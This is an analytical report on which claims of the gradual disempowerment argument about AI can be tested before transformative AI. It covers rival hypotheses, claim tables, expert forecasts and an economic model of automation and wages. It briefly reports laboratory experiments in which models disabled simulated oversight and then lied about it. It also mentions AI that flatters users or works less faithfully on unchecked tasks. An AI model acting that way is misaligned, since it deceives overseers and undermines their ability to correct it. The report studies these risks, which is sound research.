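# Which gradual disempowerment predictions can be tested before transformative AI

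## The gradual disempowerment argument and what would count as a test

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through many small replacements of people by AI. The idea comes from research on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most of that research has dealt with abrupt events, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen or a deceptive AI system seizing power. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., ICML 2025) describes a slower route to the same end. In this account, companies, officials and audiences choose AI over people because it does the job better or costs less, and no AI system has to plot anything. After enough of these choices, people have little say in how their societies run.

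If disempowerment is gradual, some of it may already be visible. Chatbots built on large language models reached the general public at the end of 2022, so 2023 to 2026 are the first years in which anyone could look for it. But it is far from obvious that the argument predicts anything for those years, which makes it unclear whether finding no loss of influence in the data would count against the argument or be what it implies.

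### The causal chain

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, the web edition of the paper, break the argument into six claims. In paraphrase:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They steer explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and they have an implicit hold as well, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
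3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful to people, AI may chase the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Drift in one system worsens drift in the others. Economic power can buy favourable regulation, for example, which brings in more economic power.
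6. If the drift goes far enough, especially in several systems at once, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

The gradual disempowerment argument concerns societal alignment, the degree to which an economy, culture or state produces what people want, whether because people steer it or because it depends on them.

For example, shops sell coffee because people pay for it, and most people can pay because an employer needs their work. If AI came to do that work, including running companies, the former employees would like coffee as much as ever but have less to spend. More and more of the money would belong to automated firms that trade with each other and buy electricity, chips and land. The owner of a hillside that grew coffee would then earn more by covering it with solar panels. Coffee drinkers' wishes would have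 little effect on how the owner used the land, even though nobody had banned coffee or decided to act against them.

Buying the coffee is explicit steering, while being needed for work, and so having wages to buy it with, is implicit steering. The implicit kind is easy to overlook because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen a society without it. They apply the same reasoning to states. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and it would have much less reason to do so if it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead. Many governments have treated their people appallingly, but all of them still depended on people, and the ones that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. AI that replaces soldiers, clerks and taxpayers would remove that limit too.

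Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to repair another, for instance by voting for laws that protect human jobs, could fail for two reasons. Firms that profit from replacing people would spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, and those who refuse to replace people would lose ground to those who do. They conclude that disempowerment could become irreversible, and add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

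The argument is weakest on whether people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel a threat to their freedom tend to push back and form movements, which can slow a technology down or redirect it. The objection is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. But their answer rests on the direction of the incentives, which is little evidence of whether those incentives would outweigh the resistance. Jedlička also stresses that societies respond to what they expect, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail make it fail. Expectations can also prevent the expected outcome, which complicates any test. A warning about disempowerment might prompt laws that prevent it, and the forecast would then turn out false even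 though the mechanism was real.

Irreversibility is also hard to test. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), survivors count as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. AI taking over a task that people used to do is not enough. Data from 2023 to 2026 could show that human influence is shrinking but not that it will never recover, so they can test at most the earlier links of the chain.

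### Transformative AI, and two degrees of disempowerment

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Muehlhauser, who quotes this definition in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encounter the term misunderstand it. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2016 version, suggested that systems might qualify if they outperform people in a wide range of jobs or make major contributions to science. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares the published definitions, finds it far from obvious how such advances would produce a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

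Taken strictly, the definition depends on AI's effects on society, not on its abilities. A system that outperformed every human expert would not count as transformative if hardly anyone used it. "Before transformative AI" therefore means before the large social change, which may come some time after AI gains the abilities that make it possible.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. It is relative when people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks, and absolute when they can no longer secure basic needs. The former employees in the coffee example might live better than before on a state dividend, yet have no say over its size or anything else of consequence. Their disempowerment would be relative, and would become absolute if the dividend stopped covering food. Rising incomes are therefore evidence against absolute disempowerment, but weak evidence about how much influence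 people have.

### Two readings of "gradual"

The gradual disempowerment argument can be read in two ways, which differ on when humans start to lose influence. In the early-effects version, the AI of 2023 to 2026 already erodes human influence measurably. In the threshold version, little erodes until AI can replace most human work. Kulveit and colleagues use neither label, but their text allows both readings. The distinction matters because the same evidence can refute one version without affecting the other.

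Kulveit and colleagues' writing supports both a gradual loss of human influence and a late, rapid one. They write in the abstract of their conference paper that "even incremental improvements in AI capabilities can undermine human influence", which sounds like a process that starts early and adds up. On their website, however, they trace the alignment of societies to the *necessity* of human participation, which does not decline as steadily. A company that automates four fifths of its work still needs people for the remaining fifth, and those people may even be worth more to it than before, though the economics is not simple. A state with automated tax offices and human soldiers still has to keep the soldiers loyal. If people are protected because they are needed, much of that protection could last until quite late and then disappear quickly.

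Disempowerment need not happen at the same time in every domain. AI might displace people early in newspapers and music, since audiences can easily switch to AI-made material, while people might keep their influence over the economy for as long as some essential work still requires them. It is therefore better to test the argument's claims individually than to test the argument as a whole.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, also describes a threshold in its discussion of personal autonomy. It says that small losses of individual autonomy could build up across economic, political and social systems until they set off wider effects. The report calls this possibility highly speculative and adds that researchers have no methods for detecting or measuring such aggregate effects. The lack of methods matters more for testing, because the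 effects could be happening without appearing in the data.

### What makes an observation a test

Critics have long complained that arguments about existential risk from AI cannot be tested. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a comparison of opposing opinions on AI risk, identifies this as a root disagreement between the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Andreessen holds that such arguments lack falsifiable content, and Yudkowsky answers with a specific scenario of an AI system escaping. The gradual disempowerment argument has no single dramatic scenario, so testing it requires a standard that applies to trends.

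An observation can count as a test of the gradual disempowerment argument if the argument makes it more or less probable than rival views do. An observation that fits the argument and its rivals equally well doesn't support the argument over them.

One rival view treats AI as another technology to which people adapt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI methods are invented, turned into products and adopted at different speeds, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control throughout, with a growing part of human work consisting of controlling AI. They give no probabilities, but they try to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Kapoor, Bommasani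 and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the speed of social change.

The other rival hypothesis is sudden loss of control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the "decisive" hypothesis, on which abrupt, large-scale events kill humanity or cripple it beyond recovery. She contrasts it with an "accumulative" hypothesis, on which smaller harms weaken society until some trigger brings it down. The accumulative hypothesis is close to gradual disempowerment, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires neither a trigger nor a collapse, and the replacement of people could look like success for most of the process.

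Official documents often use "loss of control" for both the sudden and the gradual case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to cover both passively ceding control to AI and AI systems actively undermining control. A footnote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss of control from passive loss of control, which is over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions. The active form is the rival scenario to gradual disempowerment.

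The table shows how four possible observations relate to the two versions of the argument and the two rival positions. The entries are inferences from these positions, not forecasts by the people who hold them.

| Observation by the end of 2026 | Early-effects version | Threshold version | AI as normal technology | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and pay barely change | Surprising | Expected | Expected | Compatible |
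| Income shifts from workers to owners of AI | Expected | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Managers and officials keep formal authority but can no longer check or reverse AI decisions | Expected | Surprising if widespread | Surprising | Compatible |
| AI systems get around their overseers in laboratory tests | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Expected |

Little change in the labour market counts against the early-effects version of the argument. It doesn't help distinguish the threshold version from the normal technology view, because those two disagree greatly about, say, the 2040s but hardly at all about 2025. A shift of income towards the owners of AI would fit both disempowerment and normal technology, since Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to bring the ills of earlier technologies, including inequality.

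Existing figures on AI use are also open to conflicting interpretations, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). People have taken up AI at unprecedented speed, which suggests low barriers to its spread. But the lack of economy-wide effects could mean that firms are slow to absorb AI, or that productivity is in the flat early part of a J-curve, in which gains arrive only after firms have reorganised around a technology.

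The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Such evidence of disobedience should raise estimates of the risk of sudden loss of control. It has little bearing on gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if AI systems were perfectly obedient.

The best way to distinguish the early-effects version from the normal-technology view is to observe whether people who supervise AI for a living keep real authority or only formal authority. The normal-technology view holds that these supervisors are in control, while the disempowerment view holds that they may be signing off on decisions they have no practical way to refuse. Employment statistics would not distinguish between the two cases.

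AI's abilities have meanwhile grown much more than these social measures reflect. As of December 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Karnofsky gave major contributions to science as one example of what might make AI transformative. Yet only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune (December 2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Part of the gap may come from the abilities themselves, since Kapoor and colleagues see AI doing far better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. The rest depends on how firms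 and governments use AI, and a mathematical proof doesn't show whether employers and tax offices need people less than they did in 2022.

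## What the scenarios say about 2023 to 2026

Most people who describe gradual disempowerment give no dates, so what they predict for 2023 to 2026 depends on how they word each claim. The first public version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes AI companions in the present tense, predicts pressure on decision-makers "soon", and predicts that governments will lose interest in their citizens only if AI comes to do a large part of all work. A reader who doesn't separate these claims could conclude either that the process is well under way or that nothing should have happened yet.

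The table sorts fourteen claims from the paper into four classes: things Kulveit and colleagues describe as already true, pressures they expect soon, mechanisms that should work gradually, and outcomes that follow only after AI has broadly replaced people. The last column gives this report's own assessment of each claim.

| Class | Claim and wording | Condition | Can data from 2023 to 2026 test it? |
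|---|---|---|---|
| Already true | "we are currently seeing the rise of dedicated AI romantic partners" | None | Yes, through surveys, though heavy use would not show lost influence |
| Already true | AI "subtly guides what is created" even when it only assists a human writer | None | Yes, by experiment |
| Already true | The "Sydney" chatbot persona is "an early example of a cultural strain" that machines reproduce easily | None | Partly, by comparing models trained with and without text about it |
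| Already true | "Companies building AI systems are incentivized to push against some forms of AI regulation" | None | Yes, but every regulated industry has this incentive |
| Already true | AI works in "a regulatory vacuum", with few of the legal costs of human labour | None | Yes, by reading tax and labour law |
| Soon | "Decision-makers at all levels will soon face pressures to reduce human involvement" | None stated | Evidence of pressure would support it; a lack of pressure refutes nothing until someone dates "soon" |
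| By degrees | Firms and individuals invest less in human skills "even before automation is fully realized" | People expect AI to take over a task | Yes |
| By degrees | Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind their competitors | AI makes better and faster business decisions than people | Only in trades where AI already meets the condition |
| By degrees | AI-made works "find their way back into AI training data" and shape later models | AI output circulates in public | Yes for the loop, hardly for any harm from it |
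| By degrees | Life without AI becomes "increasingly costly", socially and culturally | AI mediates a large part of culture | Partly, among heavy users such as students |
| After broad replacement | "money will cease to mainly flow to workers" | AI labour replaces human labour | No |
| After broad replacement | States have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation" | Taxes on AI profits fund most of the state | Not directly; oil states offer a comparison |
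| After broad replacement | Governments need not fear that soldiers or police will refuse orders | AI does most of the work of the security forces | No |
| After broad replacement | People cannot afford necessities in a rich economy | AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials | No |

Existing data can best test the claims that matter least to the predicted catastrophe. For example, chatbots could have millions of devoted users without people losing any influence over governments and firms. The claims at the bottom of the table describe the catastrophe itself, but they depend on conditions that no economy had met by 2026.

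### What the present-tense claims can show

In January 2026, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published an August 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper. Asked for the best example of cultural disempowerment so far, he described OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. Many users were so attached to the older model that OpenAI gave in to their protests. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed him, Duvenaud conceded that this "isn't an example of disempowerment in itself", because people wanted the model and got it. He thinks it shows how readily people will campaign for AI systems to receive resources. In his view, the harm comes later, when people make fewer of the decisions and their wishes have less effect on which models survive.

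The Sydney case comes closer to a new mechanism. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes turned into a volatile, occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text went into the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that unrelated models such as Llama 3.1 405B fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. They suggest that the Sydney character spreads because machines reproduce it easily, whereas older culture spread because of what it did for people.

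People played a large part in spreading it, however, because users found Sydney fascinating and shared the conversations. A model that plays Sydney when prompted may also just be imitating a character from its training data. A stricter test would train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes text about Sydney, then compare how often each adopts the persona unprompted. Kulveit and colleagues call the actual harms small and note that companies now usually adjust their public models to stop the behaviour. These adjustments suggest that people are keeping control.

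The claim about regulation is only that AI companies have an incentive to oppose some rules, not that they have succeeded or have more power than other industries. The tobacco industry, which Kulveit and colleagues use as an example, spent decades influencing both laws and public attitudes without AI. Records of lobbying by AI companies would therefore fit gradual disempowerment and the view of AI as a normal technology equally well. Distinguishing the two would require further evidence, for instance that firms were winning these disputes because they no longer depended on workers who could strike.

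The paper's description of the economy at the start of 2025 counts against the early-effects version. Kulveit and colleagues write that algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics have taken over only a small number of choices, and that individual people still guide most economic activity. They add that the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century.

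Of the predictions Kulveit and colleagues make, the best one to test early is that people will invest less in human skills. It depends on what people expect AI to do, so it can come true before AI replaces anyone. A student who expects AI to do most translation by 2030 has a reason to study something else in 2026, even if translators still earn a good living. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to reinforce itself, because AI becomes a more attractive replacement as fewer people train.

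To support the disempowerment argument, training and education would have to fall as a whole, or at least in the skills that give people a say in important decisions. Duvenaud describes the end point as a world in which investors see no reason to fund universities or anything else that develops people. Falling enrolment in one subject isn't enough, because students who move from translation to nursing, for example, are adapting as people did to earlier technologies, which the normal-technology view also predicts.

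### Small steps towards a high threshold

Kulveit and colleagues write in their conclusion that many smaller shifts could add up to a loss of human influence "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". But their economic argument depends on AI being very different from all earlier machines. Earlier automation generally moved people into more complex work. A calculator, for example, does the arithmetic but leaves a person to decide what is worth calculating. Drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, they argue that this pattern breaks when machines can perform "the full range of human cognitive tasks", but they give little reason for it to break before then.

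The two statements are compatible if one describes how AI improves and the other describes the end result. A long series of modest improvements could end in machines that do nearly everything, without any breakthrough. But on this reading, we can't infer from "incremental" when the losses begin. If only the end result breaks the old pattern, people might lose no economic influence for most of that process, and in the paper's illustrative figure, wages grow before they collapse. The economic chapter therefore supports the threshold version much better than the early-effects version.

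The scenario in the chapter on culture requires far less capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people already use AI-made stories, songs and pictures widely because they are cheap and AI can tailor them to each person, even though AI cannot always match the best human work. Being good enough for the price is much easier than doing everything a mind can do. If the early-effects version is true in any area, culture is a likely one.

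The argument about states has several separate thresholds. The claim about taxes applies only once AI produces a large part of national output, and the claim about soldiers applies only once machines can replace an army and a police force. AI may be closer to the threshold in law, since it already drafts contracts and analyses legal documents, but the paper describes AI judges only as conceivable in the future. A study that found no effect on courts by 2026 would not test the claims about tax revenue or security forces.

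Some of the conditional claims contain a general principle that researchers can test without AI. For example, if states treat citizens well because they need their taxes, states with another source of income should treat citizens worse. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where many members of the extended royal family hold make-work jobs and have little political freedom, with Norway, where a strong democratic government shared out the oil wealth. Norway suggests that institutions can survive this kind of income if they are already strong when it begins, which seriously complicates the argument about AI profits.

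Duvenaud also offers two cases from Canada as signs that economic need protects freedom of movement. He thinks governments there ended pandemic lockdowns earlier than public health officials wanted because the economy needed people to go out and work. In the summer of 2025, the province of New Brunswick banned even walks in the woods because of the fire hazard but let industrial activity continue. These cases are suggestive, but he picked them to illustrate his view, and a government might end a lockdown because voters were tired of it. At most, they support the idea that being useful protects people, and they don't indicate when AI might make people less useful.

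### Duvenaud on the short run

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that gradual disempowerment is happening "in a few small ways already". One of his examples was that ordinary savers could not buy shares in Anthropic or xAI because both were privately owned. He said nobody had set out to exclude these savers, but they were missing one of the biggest creations of wealth in history.

He also said that the short run "looks really good for the average human". He was describing the early phase of an economy that AI already largely runs, in which goods and services become much cheaper and people are "sort of disempowered" but comfortable. The frightening phase comes later, after the machine economy has doubled in size many times and something basic such as land or power becomes scarce. Duvenaud similarly forecasts that politicians who take advice from AI will do their jobs better at first, and that voters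 will feel better represented.

If Duvenaud is right, rising living standards would not be evidence against gradual disempowerment even after AI had replaced most workers, so they are certainly not evidence against it in 2026. Satisfaction with politicians would also be weak evidence. He compares people to a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each meal looks like evidence that the farmer means well, but a farmer fattening the turkey for slaughter would feed it too. He says that in many worlds where people are disempowered, it would be hard to tell "until the day".

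The comparison is a good reason to be careful with welfare statistics, but it also makes the argument harder to support with evidence. If a good year is as likely under the disempowerment view as under rival views, it should not raise anyone's confidence in disempowerment. Duvenaud acknowledges this problem, and some of his co-authors have been working on an index of concrete indicators. Until someone names something that should get worse early, the claim that disempowerment has begun in small ways rests on examples that people can interpret as evidence for or against it.

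Duvenaud also doesn't expect the process to stay gradual. He thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment, perhaps until AI runs much of the military, followed by a fast loss of control such as a coup or a takeover by misaligned AI. Historians might then record only the sudden event and conclude that the rival hypothesis was right, even if years of gradual loss had made the event possible. He sees a 70 to 80% chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. That estimate covers sudden as well as gradual routes, and almost anything that happens in 2026 would be consistent with it.

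### Accounts with and without dates

Earlier writers disagreed about whether the early stages would be visible. Christiano's March 2019 online essay, *What failure looks like*, describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of what they cannot. It gives no date. His replies to readers suggest that there may be little time to collect evidence, although the phrase "slow-rolling" suggests decades of data. He writes that possibly catastrophic AI will probably come only shortly before an explosion of technological progress, and that the period in which people could still have acted might look "pretty brief" to an onlooker. He adds that if a structure that harvests the energy of a whole star exists in 2050, it is unclear that anyone will care what happened in 2048.

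Another reader, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, commented that the same essay "seems like what is happening now", because existing algorithms were already making society worse at pursuing anything that can't be measured quickly. So in 2019 the essay already had both an early-effects and a threshold reading, and its author leaned towards the threshold reading.

A third reader, Tobias Baumann, asked why powerful AI should make these problems worse, given that human organisations have always chased easy measurements. Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of whatever works, which favours goals that someone can measure. If he is right, organisations that adopt machine learning should neglect unmeasured goals more than similar organisations that don't, and researchers could test this now. Evidence that schools or companies chase targets would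 not be enough, because they did so long before 2023.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI which Kulveit and colleagues quote, describes a mechanism with more observable stages. Competition pushes institutions to automate their internal work to operate faster. Automated companies then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies, because those deals also close faster. Eventually they form a closed "production web" that doesn't need people as workers or customers. Critch and Russell give no date in that passage, but the preference for automated trading partners should appear well before the web closes. Procurement data could show whether automated firms favor automated suppliers over others with similar price and quality. Such a preference would support the early part of the mechanism, but the web would still be far from closed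 if it sold most of its output to people.

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, an essay from October 2024, Critch (2024) estimates the risk of human extinction by two routes. He gives a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and that this leads to extinction. He gives a further 50% chance that people survive the arrival of AGI but gradually cede control of the Earth to it, and die out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He places 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. In the discussion of the essay, he confirmed that the two risks do not overlap, which makes an 85% chance of extinction by 2050.

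These numbers are extreme, and the essay presents them more as a personal forecast than as the result of a derivation. Their merit is that events could prove them badly wrong. But the gradual route starts only after AGI exists, and most of its risk falls in the 2030s, so someone who shared Critch's view in 2024 would not have expected people to lose much control by the end of 2026. Little loss of control in those years is therefore almost no evidence against the forecast. Strong evidence against it would be that, in the late 2030s, AGI had existed for years and industries still depended on human workers and customers.

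Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis predicts more about the early years, because it requires harms to build up before anything breaks. The passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote compares the process to slowly boiling a frog and gives no dates. On her account, AI incidents should accumulate over the years, and each shock should leave institutions a little less able to cope with the next. The number of incidents would be a poor test, because it will rise with AI use even if society copes well. The speed at which institutions recover from comparable incidents would be a better test, though four years may include too few of them to show a trend.

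### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson, who has written about how small groups could use AI to seize power, accepts much of the paper's mechanism but disputes who would lose. In his reply, he argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on either misaligned AI, which pursues aims its users do not share, or a concentration of power among a few people.

Davidson's economic argument is that even if wages disappear, somebody owns the machines, so all income still goes to people as long as AI systems earn nothing for themselves. Competition doesn't obviously change this, because an owner can let AI run a business without supervision and still collect the profits. Most people could end up with almost nothing, but a minority of owners would then have enormous power, so humanity as a whole would not be disempowered. Davidson makes a similar argument about governments. A few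 dozen people lead the main AI powers and companies, and if their AI systems were honest, these people would learn in good time that they were about to lose control. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone despite well-aligned AI is about one-tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

He does find one distinctive version coherent, in which AI serves its users imperfectly without seeking power, and people keep deploying it because their competitors do. People might even come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger.

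80,000 Hours put the cultural part of the objection to Duvenaud, that if people still have most of the money, they will still decide what kind of culture is profitable. Duvenaud agreed that a market for human tastes could survive, but expected it to be tiny compared with the culture that machines make for one another, and easy to overrun. On ownership, he pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which held the land and the political connections but largely missed out on the new industrial wealth. He conceded that he has no decisive explanation of why human owners could not keep collecting a small income forever.

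Davidson and Duvenaud disagree less about governments than they seem to. Duvenaud says he would fear even a human dictator who did not need human citizens. He cares whether the state's incentives match its citizens' interests, and thinks it matters little whether a person or an AI is in charge. Most citizens would therefore experience Davidson's concentration of power and Duvenaud's disempowerment in much the same way. The two disagree about the final step, in which owners and rulers also lose their influence. Davidson's argument is stronger here, because nobody in the interview convincingly explains why well-informed leaders with loyal AI would let that happen.

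Given this objection, a test would have to track the median person and, separately, the small group at the top, because totals for humanity would hide the loss that Davidson considers likely. If people own all the AI companies, the human share of national income stays at 100% even when nine in ten people have lost every source of economic influence.

If Davidson's coherent version of gradual disempowerment needs imperfectly aligned AI, laboratory results can also help test it. Researchers can measure now, without waiting for the economy to change, whether models work less faithfully on tasks that users cannot check than on tasks that they can. A large and lasting gap would make this version more plausible, and a small one would make it less plausible.

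Davidson and Duvenaud also disagree about how visible the process would be. Davidson expects a gradual process to be noticeable as it starts, which would give people time to understand it and respond. Duvenaud uses the analogy of a turkey that doesn't learn of the danger until its last day. A lack of visible problems in 2026 is therefore some evidence that the process had not begun if Davidson is right, but hardly any if Duvenaud is.

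### A definition that no null result can touch

The term "transformative AI" creates another obstacle to testing. On the strict definition, AI is transformative only if it changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Suppose someone claims that people will lose their influence once transformative AI arrives, and by 2035 society has barely changed. This wouldn't refute the claim, because AI that has barely changed society is not transformative. For the same reason, a study that found no detectable effect could never count against it.

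The claim would still be refuted if AI transformed society while people kept their influence over it. The definition protects the claim only where little changes, which is the case that matters for 2023 to 2026 because many social measures have changed little in those years. The phrase "before transformative AI" can also mislead for this reason, because if we select the years before AI had large social effects, we learn nothing by finding no such effects in them.

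Defining the condition by what AI can do avoids circularity. For instance, the claim could apply to an occupation once AI can do nine tenths of its tasks at least as well as a person and at lower cost. Researchers could check this by giving AI the tasks, without looking at employment, wages or anyone's influence. If AI passed and the people in that occupation kept both their pay and their authority, the claim would have failed for that occupation. Kulveit and colleagues state a condition of this kind when they write of machines that can perform the full range of cognitive tasks.

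Their claim about taxes depends on a different type of condition, the actual use of AI, and is not circular either. Public accounts can show how much of a government's revenue comes from AI profits. Whether citizens keep their rights and representation is a separate question.

Even with a definition based on ability, a defender of the claim can always say that too little time has passed, because firms and governments can take years to adopt something that already works. The objection changes from "not yet transformative" to "not yet adopted". The claim therefore has to specify in advance both a level of ability and a delay, for example that the effect should appear within five years. Kulveit and colleagues specify no delays. Software would be a natural field for a test, because AI agents can already do much of the work there. But a null result among programmers would apply only to programming,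 because the paper's main economic claim concerns a world in which displaced workers have no other kind of work to move to.

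## Why wages could rise before human labour loses its value

Kulveit and colleagues include a graph in which wages grow, then collapse before full automation. It simplifies simulations that the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh ran in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Their model explains why a loss of economic influence could begin with pay rises, and it gives some idea of which statistics would change first.

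### The model

Korinek and Suh divide all work into tiny tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. The tasks differ in complexity, which they would measure by how much computation a machine needs for each one. At any moment, people can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, called the frontier. The frontier rises exponentially, as computing power has.

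A common objection to such models is that new technology creates new jobs. Korinek and Suh answer that these jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, typing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these before chatbots existed.

The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another. A hospital that can analyse scans for almost nothing still needs someone to turn patients in bed, and that person's time may become more valuable as the hospital treats more patients. If machines can do a share $b$ of the tasks, output is

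$$Y = A\left[b^{1/\sigma}K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-b)^{1/\sigma}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is the general level of technology. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one task can replace another, and tasks are complements when $\sigma$ is below 1. Korinek and Suh set $\sigma$ to 0.5 in their main simulations. They choose units so that one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour.

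Automation affects pay in two opposite ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that only people can do. It also crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers their wages. With a fixed amount of capital, the first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.5, $A$ is 1 and there are three units of capital per worker, the wage is 1 when machines can do none of the tasks, 2.25 when they can do half, and 1 again when they can do three quarters.

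Automation makes investment more profitable, so capital grows. More machines make the remaining human work scarcer and better paid. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to the pace of automation.

The formula above holds only while labour is scarce, that is, while $K/L$ is greater than $b/(1-b)$. Below that threshold, there are more workers than can be usefully employed in human-only tasks. Some of them do better by taking on work that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to $A$, which is what a unit of capital earns. Output is then $A(K+L)$. This can happen well before machines can do every task.

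### A worked example

With $A = 1$, $L = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the formulas for output and the wage become

$$Y = \frac{1}{b^2/K + (1-b)^2/L} \qquad w = \frac{(1-b)^2\,Y^2}{L^2}$$

The table uses illustrative numbers to show how an imaginary economy changes as machines take on more tasks and capital grows.

| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
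| 70% | 3 | 3.95 | 1.40 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 10.99 | 1.21 | 11% |
| 99% | 20 | 21.00 | 1.00 | 5% |

To check the second row, $0.49/3 + 0.09$ is about 0.253, so output is about 3.95. The wage is $0.09 \times 3.95^2$, or about 1.40, which is 36% of output.

The last row needs the other formula because capital is 20, and labour would be scarce there only if capital were above 99. If all the workers stayed in the 1% of tasks that only people can do, they would earn about 0.04 each. They earn more by competing directly with machines, so output is $20 + 1$ and the wage is 1.

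Workers in the third row earn 21% more than they did at the start, although their share of income has fallen by more than three quarters. The starting point exaggerates the gain somewhat, because the first row lies exactly on the boundary where labour stops being scarce, and the wage there is the lowest possible when machines can do half the tasks. Labour's share can fall without the wage dropping below its starting level.

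### When wages rise forever, and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, all starting from an economy in which workers receive 66% of income. In the business-as-usual scenario, human work has no maximum complexity, and the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year. Output grows by about 2% a year, wages grow almost as fast, and workers' share of income falls slightly.

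Two scenarios assume a ceiling on the complexity of human work. If machines reach it after 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before full automation. If machines reach it after five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that machines cannot take over, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse in that scenario too, but start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

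If machines reach a ceiling, wages collapse however much people save. Without a ceiling, the outcome depends on the speed of automation. Using Korinek and Suh's parameter values, there are two critical speeds, 9% and 18% a year, for the rate at which the human-only fraction of tasks shrinks:

- Up to 9%, wages eventually grow as fast as output, and the labour share settles above zero.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages grow forever but more slowly than output, so the labour share dwindles towards zero.
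- Above 18%, automation outruns investment and wages collapse.

At 12%, for example, output would eventually grow by 18% a year and wages by 12%, which would halve the labour share about every 12 years. So a labour share that is falling towards zero doesn't imply that wages will ever fall. (The paper's main text wrongly gives the limit of the labour share in this middle range as one, while the proof in the appendix gives zero.)

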